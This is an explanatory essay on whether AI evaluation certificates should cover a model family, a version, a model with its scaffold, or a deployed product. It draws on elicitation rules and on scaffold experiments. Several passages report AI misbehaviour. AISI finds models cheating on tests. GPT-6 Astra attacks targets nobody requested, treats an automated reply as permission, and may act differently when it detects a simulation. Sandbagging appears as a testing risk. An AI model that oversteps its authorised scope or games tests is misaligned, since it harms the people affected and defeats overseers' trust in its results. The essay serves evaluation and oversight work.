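# What an AI evaluation certificate should cover: the model family, the model with its scaffold, or the deployed configuration

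## What an evaluation certificate can cover

An AI evaluation certificate is a statement by a responsible body that a named AI model or product met a stated requirement under stated test conditions. The requirement might be that a language model gives a novice no real help with a chemical weapon, or that a chat application refuses 99 per cent of requests for such help. The certificate's scope is the set of models, versions and configurations it applies to.

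Deciding what a certificate covers is simple when every item sold is a copy of the one tested, but this is rarely true of AI models. Testers and customers use a model with different prompts, tools and software, and the developer may change either setup, or the model itself, a few weeks later. A body that certifies test results must therefore decide whether a certificate covers a whole family of related models, one version of one model, that version together with particular software, or the exact configuration that customers use.

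### One model sold in three forms

A developer sells an imaginary model called Heron in three forms. The first is a plain programming interface: a customer's program sends text to Heron over the internet and gets text back. The second is a chat application for the public. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) to every conversation, and a filter blocks requests and replies about weapons. The third is a coding agent with a shell, the text window through which programmers run commands on a computer. With a shell, Heron can open files, install software, run a program, read the error message and try again.

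All three forms run on the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. One fixed set of weights is a model version. If the developer retrains Heron in March and swaps in the new weights, customers have a new version, whether or not the name changes. (EU usage also counts the same model with different tools or safeguards as a version; below, "version" means the weights alone unless EU rules are at issue.)

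Tools are external functions the model can call, such as a web search or the shell. The scaffold is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, runs its tool calls and combines its outputs. In the coding agent, the scaffold controls how many attempts Heron gets at a bug and how much of a long error log it receives. The programming interface has almost no scaffold until a customer writes one.

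Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, classifiers and access limits a developer uses to try to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Refusal training changes Heron's weights, so it is present in all three forms, while the filter protects only the chat application. Hosting means the computers the model runs on and their settings. To save money, a cloud company that offers Heron might store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation), which can slightly alter the outputs. The deployed configuration is all of these together, as users encounter them.

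The word "family" has two senses. A model family is a set of related models, such as Anthropic's Claude models Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which share a lineage and differ in size. In product certification, a product family is a group of configurations that the certifier treats as one product because they share the features that matter to the test. Heron's three forms could make up a product family with a single set of weights, while Heron Large and Heron Mini would be a model family with two. A certificate for "the Heron family" could cover either, and the evidence needed would differ. To certify the model family, the certifier must show that a result carries over from one set of weights to another; to certify the product family, it must show that the result holds when the prompt, tools or filter change.

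### What behaviour depends on

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the dependence into a short formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed product, and M is the model's weights. S is what surrounds the model: prompt, memory, retrieval (fetching documents for the model to read), user interface and tools. C is the context of use, including the users, the kind of task and human oversight. They call S "scaffolding", which is broader than the scaffold in the coding agent. They don't list filters or hosting, but both fit most naturally under S. They use the formula to argue that tests of the model alone cannot establish how a deployed product will behave.

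For Heron, M is the same in all three forms, while S and C vary. Programmers working in a company's code ask for different things than members of the public with questions about medicines. The function f also involves chance, because Heron picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on two tries. B is therefore a set of possible behaviours, each with some frequency.

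No tester can measure M by itself. To test Heron, someone has to write a prompt, limit the length of the reply and choose how to score it. A so-called test of the model is therefore a test of the model in a simple setup chosen by the tester. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that most of the influential tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people intend) are of this type, scoring single outputs under fixed inputs.

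A test measures f at one point (m, s, c), or at a few such points, where m, s and c are the particular weights, surroundings and context tested. A certificate with scope Σ is a claim that the requirement holds at every (M, S, C) in Σ. Σ is nearly always larger than the set of tested points, so the claim about the untested points depends on inference. The four candidates differ in how much they leave to inference.

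| Object of the certificate | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | A name and a lineage | Which weights; all of S and C | Heron Large, Heron Mini and next spring's Heron, in any product |
| Model version | One set of weights | All of S and C | The March weights, in the chat application or in a customer's own agent |
| Model with a named scaffold | The weights and the software that runs the tool calls | System prompt, filters and hosting, unless the certificate names them; C | The March weights inside release 2.1 of the coding agent |
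| Deployed configuration | The weights and all of S | Most of C | The chat application as the public finds it on the day of the test |

Even the narrowest of these certificates cannot fully fix C. A certifier can limit it on paper to "for customer service, with adult users", but nobody can control what the users type. The narrowest certificate also expires soonest because, read strictly, it lapses when the developer rewrites one sentence of the system prompt. A certificate for the model family would remain valid through most updates, but it would cover models that nobody tested and perhaps some that do not exist yet. A product-family certificate would lie in between, covering one set of weights and a defined range of S.

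### Model and system in published results

Researchers who study evaluation already separate the model from the product around it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI and extracted 730 recommendations. Two reviewers labelled each recommendation by what it concerned. "Model" covered versions, weights, fine-tuning and access. "System" covered deployed or integrated systems that use a model, and the reviewers kept it distinct from "model" where behaviour depends on the integration. "Environment" covered users, incentives and the deployment setting. The three labels correspond closely to M, S and C. A recommendation could carry several labels; 36 per cent concerned the system, 19 per cent the model and 11 per cent the environment.

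Reuel and colleagues also built a database of 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard test sets), and grouped the results by model, benchmark and scoring method. Of the 50,461 resulting combinations, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting that a second tester would need to repeat the run. An ordinary test required only two settings, the maximum output length and the temperature, which governs how randomly the model picks its words. Tests of agents also required the scaffold and the plan and limits of the run, and every agent result lacked the plan and the limits. The database draws on a community collection that is far from complete, so developers' own reports may well include some of the missing settings. Still, a certifier who started from these records could seldom reconstruct s, the surroundings in which the model was tested.

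The names in such records can also hide a change of M. The database files a result for the version of GPT-4o dated 20 November 2024 under "GPT-4o" and keeps the date as a tag. It also merges some quantised copies with the original model. This is sensible for a catalogue because it avoids splitting one model across dozens of entries. But a certificate that did the same and dropped the tag would cover every version with that name instead of one dated version.

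Scores reported under one model name can differ widely. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9 per cent for Llama 3.2, while the group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8 per cent. Differences in set-up may explain part of the Llama 3.2 gap, but several models of different sizes share that name, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether the two organisations tested the same weights.

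The label "model card" or "system card" does not establish which configuration the testers evaluated. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes a model card as documenting the model and a system card as documenting the complete deployment, including evaluation results. In practice, companies often release a "system card" with a new model, and it can contain little detail about how the results were produced, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

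### Evaluations, audits and certificates

An evaluation measures what a model or system can do or how it behaves. An audit examines a model or system as a whole, including the processes behind it and its compliance with rules. Reuel and colleagues gave their coders these definitions, and the coders put 82 per cent of the recommendations under evaluation and 10 per cent under audit. Reuel and colleagues concede that the border is often unclear. In doubtful cases, the coders were to choose evaluation unless the recommendation plainly concerned how an organisation works.

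A certificate also needs a requirement that the object can pass or fail, and a body that answers for the verdict. An evaluator can publish Heron's score on a hacking test without setting a pass mark. An auditor can establish that Heron's developer follows its own safety procedures without testing Heron. Some evaluators have begun to state their test conditions, which are another part of a certificate. NPR describes AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. In one such disclosure, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, reported that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The disclosure helps readers judge how far to rely on the result, even though no one has declared a pass.

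In December 2026 it was unclear whether any body issued certificates for the test results of frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. The accord that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September commits the companies to outside auditors, who will assess whether internal controls work. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary and sets up no government certification process. Each company picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence, according to Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. California has done more to prepare for certification. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on standards for "independent verification organizations"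 and on a registry of evaluators, and that he asked experts to advise by November on whether to define an adequate audit. Private firms also sell accredited AI assurance. One is Schellman, whose chief executive has an obvious commercial interest in the subject and criticised the accord in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Such assurance can cover an organisation's procedures rather than a model's results, as with certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. No certificate for a frontier model's test results seems to have made the news by December 2026, but that is weak evidence that none exists, since private or Chinese schemes could have issued one with little publicity.

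### Capability results and safety results

Broadly, evaluations of the model or product either measure what a system can do or look for problematic behaviour. According to NPR, if a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may add measures against misuse, such as making it decline certain tasks for the general public; if it lies or does things nobody asked for, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

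Certifiers often use a capability result as a ceiling. They want to be able to say that no user will get more than a certain amount of dangerous help from Heron, whatever software that user writes. In the notation, the claim is about the maximum of f(m, S, C) over all the surroundings and contexts that a determined person could arrange. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Heron solves 12 of 100 hacking exercises in the chat application and 55 in the coding agent. The second result shows that 12 is not a ceiling for these weights, and 55 may not be one either, because a better scaffold might reach 70. A test shows that a model can do at least as well as its score, so treating the score as a ceiling assumes that the testers tried about as hard as anyone else will to bring out the most the model can do. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve work on prompts, tools, scaffolds,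 computing time or further training. If the assumption holds, one certificate for the model version covers all three products, since none of them can exceed the maximum.

A safety result is usually a rate. Suppose the chat application gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and the plain programming interface, which has no filter, to 30 in 1,000. Both figures can be correct, because the rate depends not only on the weights but also on the filter, the system prompt and who sends the requests. Practised attackers, for example, phrase their requests differently from curious teenagers. Unlike a maximum, which covers every lesser case, a rate applies only to the mix of requests and the setup in which it was measured, so a certificate for it needs a narrower scope, closer to the deployed configuration.

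Measurement is hard even when a certificate's scope is narrow. Anka Reuel told NPR that each time a test widens, from a model to a system to several agents working together, it adds sources of variation in the result. A certifier who tests Heron's coding agent as customers use it may therefore need many more runs to estimate a rate than one who tests single replies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings tested.

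The same test can serve either purpose, so the right scope depends on the claim as well as the test. A firm that wants to buy the coding agent cares how many bugs Heron fixes inside that agent, and has little use for knowing the most an expert could get out of the weights. A regulator who asks whether any attacker can get past the chat filter is asking a safety question about the most that any attack could achieve against that one product.

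## Certifying the model at its strongest

A certifier who wants one round of testing to cover every product built on a model can test the model at its strongest. The certifier removes the safeguards, supplies the best prompts, tools and scaffold available, and measures how much dangerous work the model can do. If even that result is below an agreed limit, one certificate can cover Heron's three forms and anything a customer builds on it next year.

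The main reason to test a model at its strongest is that people who misuse it do not keep to the developer's setup. A hacker can write a scaffold that keeps retrying a failed attack. If someone steals Heron's weights, or the developer publishes them, whoever has them can run the model without the chat filter or system prompt and train away its refusals. A regulator would learn little about what that person could do from a certificate for the chat application.

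Testing every product separately would also take too long. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a thousand companies built products on Heron, a team testing them one at a time at that pace would need 19 to 38 years, and most of the products would have changed before the team reached them.

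### The ceiling as a maximum

Let q(m, s) be the score that weights m achieve on a test of some dangerous capability in surroundings s, meaning a particular combination of prompt, tools, scaffold and filters. Let R be the set of surroundings that a given adversary can reach with their skill, money and access. The ceiling is the highest score in that set:

q\*(m, R) = max q(m, s), over all s in R

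A certifier who sets a limit L is claiming that q\*(m, R) ≤ L. Someone who holds the weights can run them with or without the developer's filter, so their R contains nearly everything open to an ordinary customer and much more. A limit certified without safeguards therefore also covers the products that have them. Someone with the weights can also retrain them, so strictly the maximum should include every modified version of m that the adversary has the resources to make.

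Nobody can try every s in R. Testers try a few, s₁ to sₙ, and keep the best score:

q̂ = max {q(m, s₁), …, q(m, sₙ)} ≤ q\*(m, R)

Every actual test therefore gives a lower bound on the ceiling, while the certifier needs an upper bound. The certifier can confidently refuse the certificate if q̂ is above L, but the ceiling may still be above L when q̂ is below it. With a limit of 60, Heron would pass with its 55 out of 100 in the coding agent. If the adversary could already use a better scaffold that would solve 70, the certificate was wrong when it was issued, even though the testers measured everything correctly.

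### How far tests fall short

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR treated its original figures as reasonable lower bounds and acknowledged that proper elicitation can make a very large difference. METR put two to three engineer-weeks of elicitation work into each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but ran the others in existing scaffolds with minor changes at most. Part of the difference between two models' horizons could therefore come from METR's work on one of them. METR could also have spent more on computing, since over 80 per cent of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged.

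METR now chooses a scaffold for each model on a small practice set of tasks, where it also fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set and checks whether the model had enough tokens (the units of text that models read and write). This should make the effort more even across models, but the results are still only lower bounds on what each model can do. The most capable models are also harder to measure because METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Better elicitation alone can't fix that, because a test needs enough hard tasks to distinguish a very strong model from an even stronger one.

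The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how results depend on the token budget. It ran several models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and gave some of them up to 100 million tokens. The models kept making progress as the budget grew, across all the budgets tested, so a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score wherever AISI had stopped.

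A score can also be too high, because a model may complete a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in the test rather than by using the ability being tested. AISI calls this cheating and reports that every model it checked for cheating attempted it, often without mentioning it in the written reasoning. Testers have to find and rescore such runs before they can treat q̂ as a lower bound. METR does this with automatic flags followed by human review.

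Published papers are an even weaker basis for a ceiling. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. Starace reports their main result, that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier at the time of evaluation on an index of general capability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. This figure measures how far published claims lag behind frontier conditions, not how much better any particular model could have scored. Still, a certifier who relied on the literature would usually start well below the ceiling.

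### Elicitation duties in the EU Code

The most detailed official rules on this kind of testing are in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories receive no certificate, and adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act.

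Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. The techniques must minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out what a model can do (under-elicitation) and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by performing badly on purpose (sandbagging). The appendix suggests fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adjusting computing time, rate limits, scaffolds and tools.

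Signatories must also match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk. In the notation above, testers must search R about as well as the adversary would. The appendix gives no headcount or budget for this, but the Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe one kind of attacker as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. If such a group put similar effort into using a stolen model, two or three engineer-weeks of elicitation would fall far short of it.

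The developer's tests must also match the expected context of use, including its scaffolds and tools. This context covers products the developer plans, as well as products that already run on similar models if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use. If programmers already use a coding agent that gets more out of models than the developer's own test software, the developer should test with something equivalent. This requirement ties the estimate of the model's strongest performance to real products, but the developer does not have to test each product as sold.

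Under Appendix 3.4, testers should get access, where appropriate, to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model that the developer has not trained to refuse. The Code's definition of a model includes such versions. Testers should also get engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the score. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods, the same minimum as in AEF-1.

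Developers' own reports make these duties hard to check. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers had reported about their leading models. Three described their elicitation:

- Anthropic reported using helpful-only variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with tools and prompts revised after failures.
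- OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts at each hacking challenge for GPT-5. It said that it applied custom training, scaffolds and prompting where relevant, without specifying which evaluations used which.
- Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and different time limits in its tests of machine-learning research.

For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry was "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done elicitation work without reporting it, and all eight models are now old. But Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai published the weights of their models in the comparison, so anyone could run them without the developer's filters. Maximum capability matters most for those models, and the reports contained nothing a certifier could have used to estimate it.

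Even the fuller reports list techniques without showing that the testers matched any particular adversary, and there is no agreed way to show this. AISI has a checklist for its own staff that covers prompts, scaffolds, tools and fixing obvious failures, but it treats the more intuitive or creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms. Two competent teams could both follow good practice and get different values of q̂.

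### Scaffolds that appear after release

Even if the testers find the best scaffold in existence, somebody may publish a better one six months later. R grows over time, so the ceiling can rise while the weights remain exactly as the certifier tested them. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that tools, prompting methods and scaffolds could improve a finished model considerably, at a small fraction of the cost of training it.

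One reply is to add a safety margin δ for improvements that the testers missed or that nobody has invented yet. The certifier then issues the certificate only if q̂ + δ ≤ L. With a margin of 20 exercises and a limit of 60, Heron's 55 would no longer pass. Past experiments give some idea of how large the margin should be. In Starace's experiment, changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points, so a margin of two or three points would be too small. But future gaps could be larger, and a certifier who uses a wide margin will refuse certificates to some harmless models.

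Another reply is to test the model again. Under the Code, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, computing power, user access or the tools available to the model. Worrying results should lead to deeper assessment. METR (2025) combines both replies in a framework text tied to the Code. The text includes trigger points, state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins", a phrase that doesn't specify how large the margins should be.

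The Code's lighter repeat evaluations need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, which include the elicitation duties. A quick automated retest with last year's scaffold would therefore miss the improvement it was supposed to detect. A certifier could avoid this by requiring each retest to include the best public scaffolds available at the time.

Retesting is also more useful when the developer still controls the weights. If a retest shows that Heron has passed the limit, the developer can then add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the certifier can cancel the certificate but nobody can recall the copies, so nearly all the protection has to come from the margin set before release. In either case, the certificate should carry a date and state the adversary's assumed budget, because no test can indefinitely support the claim that no one can get more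 out of Heron.

### Results with safeguards off

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. If that judgement holds for the model without safeguards, it also holds for the model with them, because a filter doesn't add ability. The finding of uplift doesn't carry over in the same way, because the safeguards affect how much of the help reaches customers, and a test without them can't measure that. The judgement about the threshold also depends on how well Anthropic elicited its own model's abilities.

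AISI's tests of OpenAI's models raise a similar question about hacking. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled, had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in all 12 runs. AISI described the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI acknowledged that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could each have improved the results.

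Other conditions made the exercise easier than a real attack. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result is a lower bound on what the model can do in that simulation, but not on what it could do to a company whose staff are looking out for intruders.

AISI also ran the tests without internet access, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. In earlier tests, it had allowed access so that agents could download tools and work more like human attackers, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, according to OpenAI. Cutting the connection is a sensible precaution with an unprotected model, but it probably lowers the estimate of the model's maximum capability, because a real attacker would have internet access.

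The December result shows what the public product's safeguards have to hold back, but not whether they succeed. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI had tested a pre-release version and the public model had stricter safeguards. A certifier would have to ask whether the weights had also changed.

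An earlier AISI test, published in September, shows why critics say a ceiling does not show how often a shipped product misbehaves. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI used a simulation to measure how often the model would attack targets no one had asked it to attack. The classifiers meant to block cyberattacks were switched off. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

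The 29.2 per cent rate was measured under conditions that would differ in some ways from ordinary use. Astra often requested permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might well have refused. When AISI rewrote the instructions to spell out which systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on other systems. AISI considers the main limitation of the test to be that Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

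The test shows that Astra can carry out an attack of this kind, and that it sometimes starts one without being asked when the classifiers are off. That matters to anyone who runs the model without them, including OpenAI's own staff. The test does not show how often this would happen in the public product, which OpenAI says is protected by trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. AISI noted that the standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but with the classifiers off, it could not measure how often they would.

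OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. In realistic browsing and workplace settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but both results could be right, since one set of tests involved hacking and the other office work. A few days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

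Supporters of the ceiling can reply that if no setup enables Heron to design a nerve agent, the rate of that harm is zero in every product built on Heron, whatever the system prompt says. This argument works only for harms that need a rare ability. Any competent coding agent can delete a customer's files, and any chat application can give the wrong dose of a medicine, so a ceiling on those abilities would be useless. The argument also fails once a model exceeds the limit, as the Astra models would under any strict limit on hacking. The certifier then has to test the safeguards under attack, which Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires wherever a developer relies on them to call a risk acceptable.

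## Certifying a model together with a named scaffold

A certificate for a model with a named scaffold makes a weaker claim than a ceiling. It states that one set of weights, run in one piece of software, scored at least L on a given test, or q(m, s) ≥ L for a single named s. The certifier has measured this score directly and does not have to guess how the model would do in software nobody tried.

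The argument for naming the scaffold is that Heron cannot fix a bug without software to run its commands, so the weights alone have no bug-fixing score to certify. The same weights may also score differently with a different scaffold. A firm that buys the coding agent gets both the weights and the scaffold, so a certificate for the pair covers what the firm bought.

Such a certificate is much less useful for showing that a model cannot do something, because a low score in one scaffold is only a lower bound on what the weights can do.

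### Common scaffolds and best scaffolds

A certifier still has to choose which scaffold to name. Suppose Heron solves 40 of 100 exercises in a plain scaffold that the certifier uses for every model, and 55 in its developer's own coding agent. A rival model, Egret, solves 45 in the plain scaffold and 50 in its own developer's agent. The certifier could correctly rank Egret first using the plain scaffold, or Heron first using each developer's agent.

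Testing models with a common scaffold makes them easier to compare, because a difference in score comes from the models or from how well each one fits the scaffold. The fit can matter a great deal, since a plain scaffold may lack a feature that a developer trained its model to rely on. Testing each model with its developer's best scaffold gives a better estimate of what each model can achieve, but one may then score higher partly because its developer spent more on the scaffold.

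Heron's 55 and Egret's 45 are hard to compare. Starace points out that this problem arises whenever one team measures a model in its best scaffold and another team measures a different model in a different scaffold. An unknown share of the gap between the scores then comes from the engineering of the scaffolds rather than from the models.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on one day

In September 2026 the foundation ARC Prize published two very different scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, not just on the share of games it solves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in its Provider Adapter harness.

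The two harnesses differ in what information is retained for the model. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the scaffold must send it any information it needs about the game so far. Many models also write private reasoning before each move. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning between requests. When the conversation grows long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary.

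OpenAI had complained about the effect of these settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

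The two headline scores for Astra come from different reasoning settings, "max" in the Standard harness and "high" in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize also published the results for each setting in both:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
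| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same setting, the gap is at least 35 points. Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. The gap of more than 60 points in the bottom row is odd, because a model set to do no reasoning should have little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction or another difference between the harnesses may account for part of the gain.

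The Standard result shows how models compare through the same minimal interface. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter result shows how well Astra plays with the context features OpenAI designed for it. OpenAI argues that the second setup is the fairer test because ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex use the same settings. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is good if the certificate is for those products. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

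The scores were repeated without their harness labels. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9 per cent figure, and press coverage compared it with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness alone, the improvement from Sol to Astra is 55 points instead of 92. That is still very large, but more than a third of the reported gain came from changing the harness.

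### Three scaffolds on GAIA

ARC Prize tested one model with two ways of handling memory. Starace ran a broader experiment, testing three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web search, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and acting until it answers. Planner-Actor-Rater gives the same model three roles. The planner writes a plan, the actor carries it out with tools, and the rater checks the answer and can send it back. Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan without using tools, then follow it in a fresh conversation.

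Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each. This made 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 finished. All 348 unfinished runs involved Anthropic's models, and 314 of them hit the same software fault. The results at Level 2, without the runs affected by that fault, were:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst |
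|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points |
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

Opus scored 28 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct if the faulty runs are left out, and 14 points higher if they count as failures. The fault occurred when Anthropic's service returned an error code that the company's published software library could not read. It affected 43 of Opus's 258 Planner-Actor-Rater runs and none of its ReAct runs. Opus gave 180 correct answers with Planner-Actor-Rater, which is 69.8 per cent of all 258 runs or 83.7 per cent of the 215 unaffected ones. It scored 55.8 per cent with ReAct.

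Starace treats the 28-point figure as the corrected one, but it may be too high. The fault appeared after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses out of a conversation, which is more likely in a long run, and long runs may involve harder questions. The true gap is between 14 points, if Opus would have failed all 43 lost runs, and 31 points, if it would have answered them all correctly. A certifier might also have a reason to count the failures, because a customer who used that scaffold during the incident would have lost those answers too. They therefore belong in a certificate for the service as delivered, but not in one for the model and scaffold in working order.

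Every comparison with ReAct is also affected by a difference in tools. Starace ran ReAct with the tools from an existing test package, which gave it an interactive web browser instead of the search tool and text editor that the other two scaffolds had. The 28-point gap therefore reflects differences in both the tools and the way the model works. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differ by only about 1 point, so most or even all of the gap could come from the browser.

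Some other models score differently with different scaffolds even when the tools are identical. Haiku scored 26 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini scored 11 points lower. Both differences have 95 per cent intervals that exclude zero. The better scaffold can therefore depend on the model.

Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This is intuitive, since a very capable model should need less help with planning and checking. Anthropic's models fit the prediction at Level 1, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of the three. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all five models equally, and Starace concluded that the prediction was wrong about the direction.

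The tool problem weakens that conclusion, because Opus's and Sonnet's large gaps at Level 2 both come from low scores with ReAct. The two scaffolds with the same tools differ by 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, the order Starace predicted. But Gemini's 11-point gap does not fit that order, and three models from one company are too few to establish a rule. A certifier should not assume that scaffolds will stop mattering as models improve, or that they will matter more.

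Starace ran all five models with their reasoning modes off to limit costs, so both the scores and the gaps may differ from what customers would get with reasoning on.

### Stable rankings and unstable scores

In the GAIA table, GPT-5.5 scores highest with ReAct, Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini with planner-then-executor. The top scores are close enough that chance could explain some of these changes in rank, and GPT-5.5 also leads with Planner-Actor-Rater if the faulty runs count as failures. Opus beats Sonnet and Sonnet beats Haiku with all three scaffolds. Larger differences between models seem more likely than small ones to persist when the scaffold changes.

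In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found that rankings were much steadier than scores across 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga used eight benchmarks to test whether running fewer tasks could still predict the full results. In the most relevant test, Ndzomga set aside every agent built on one scaffold, chose tasks using the remaining agents, and predicted how the excluded agents would do on the full benchmark.

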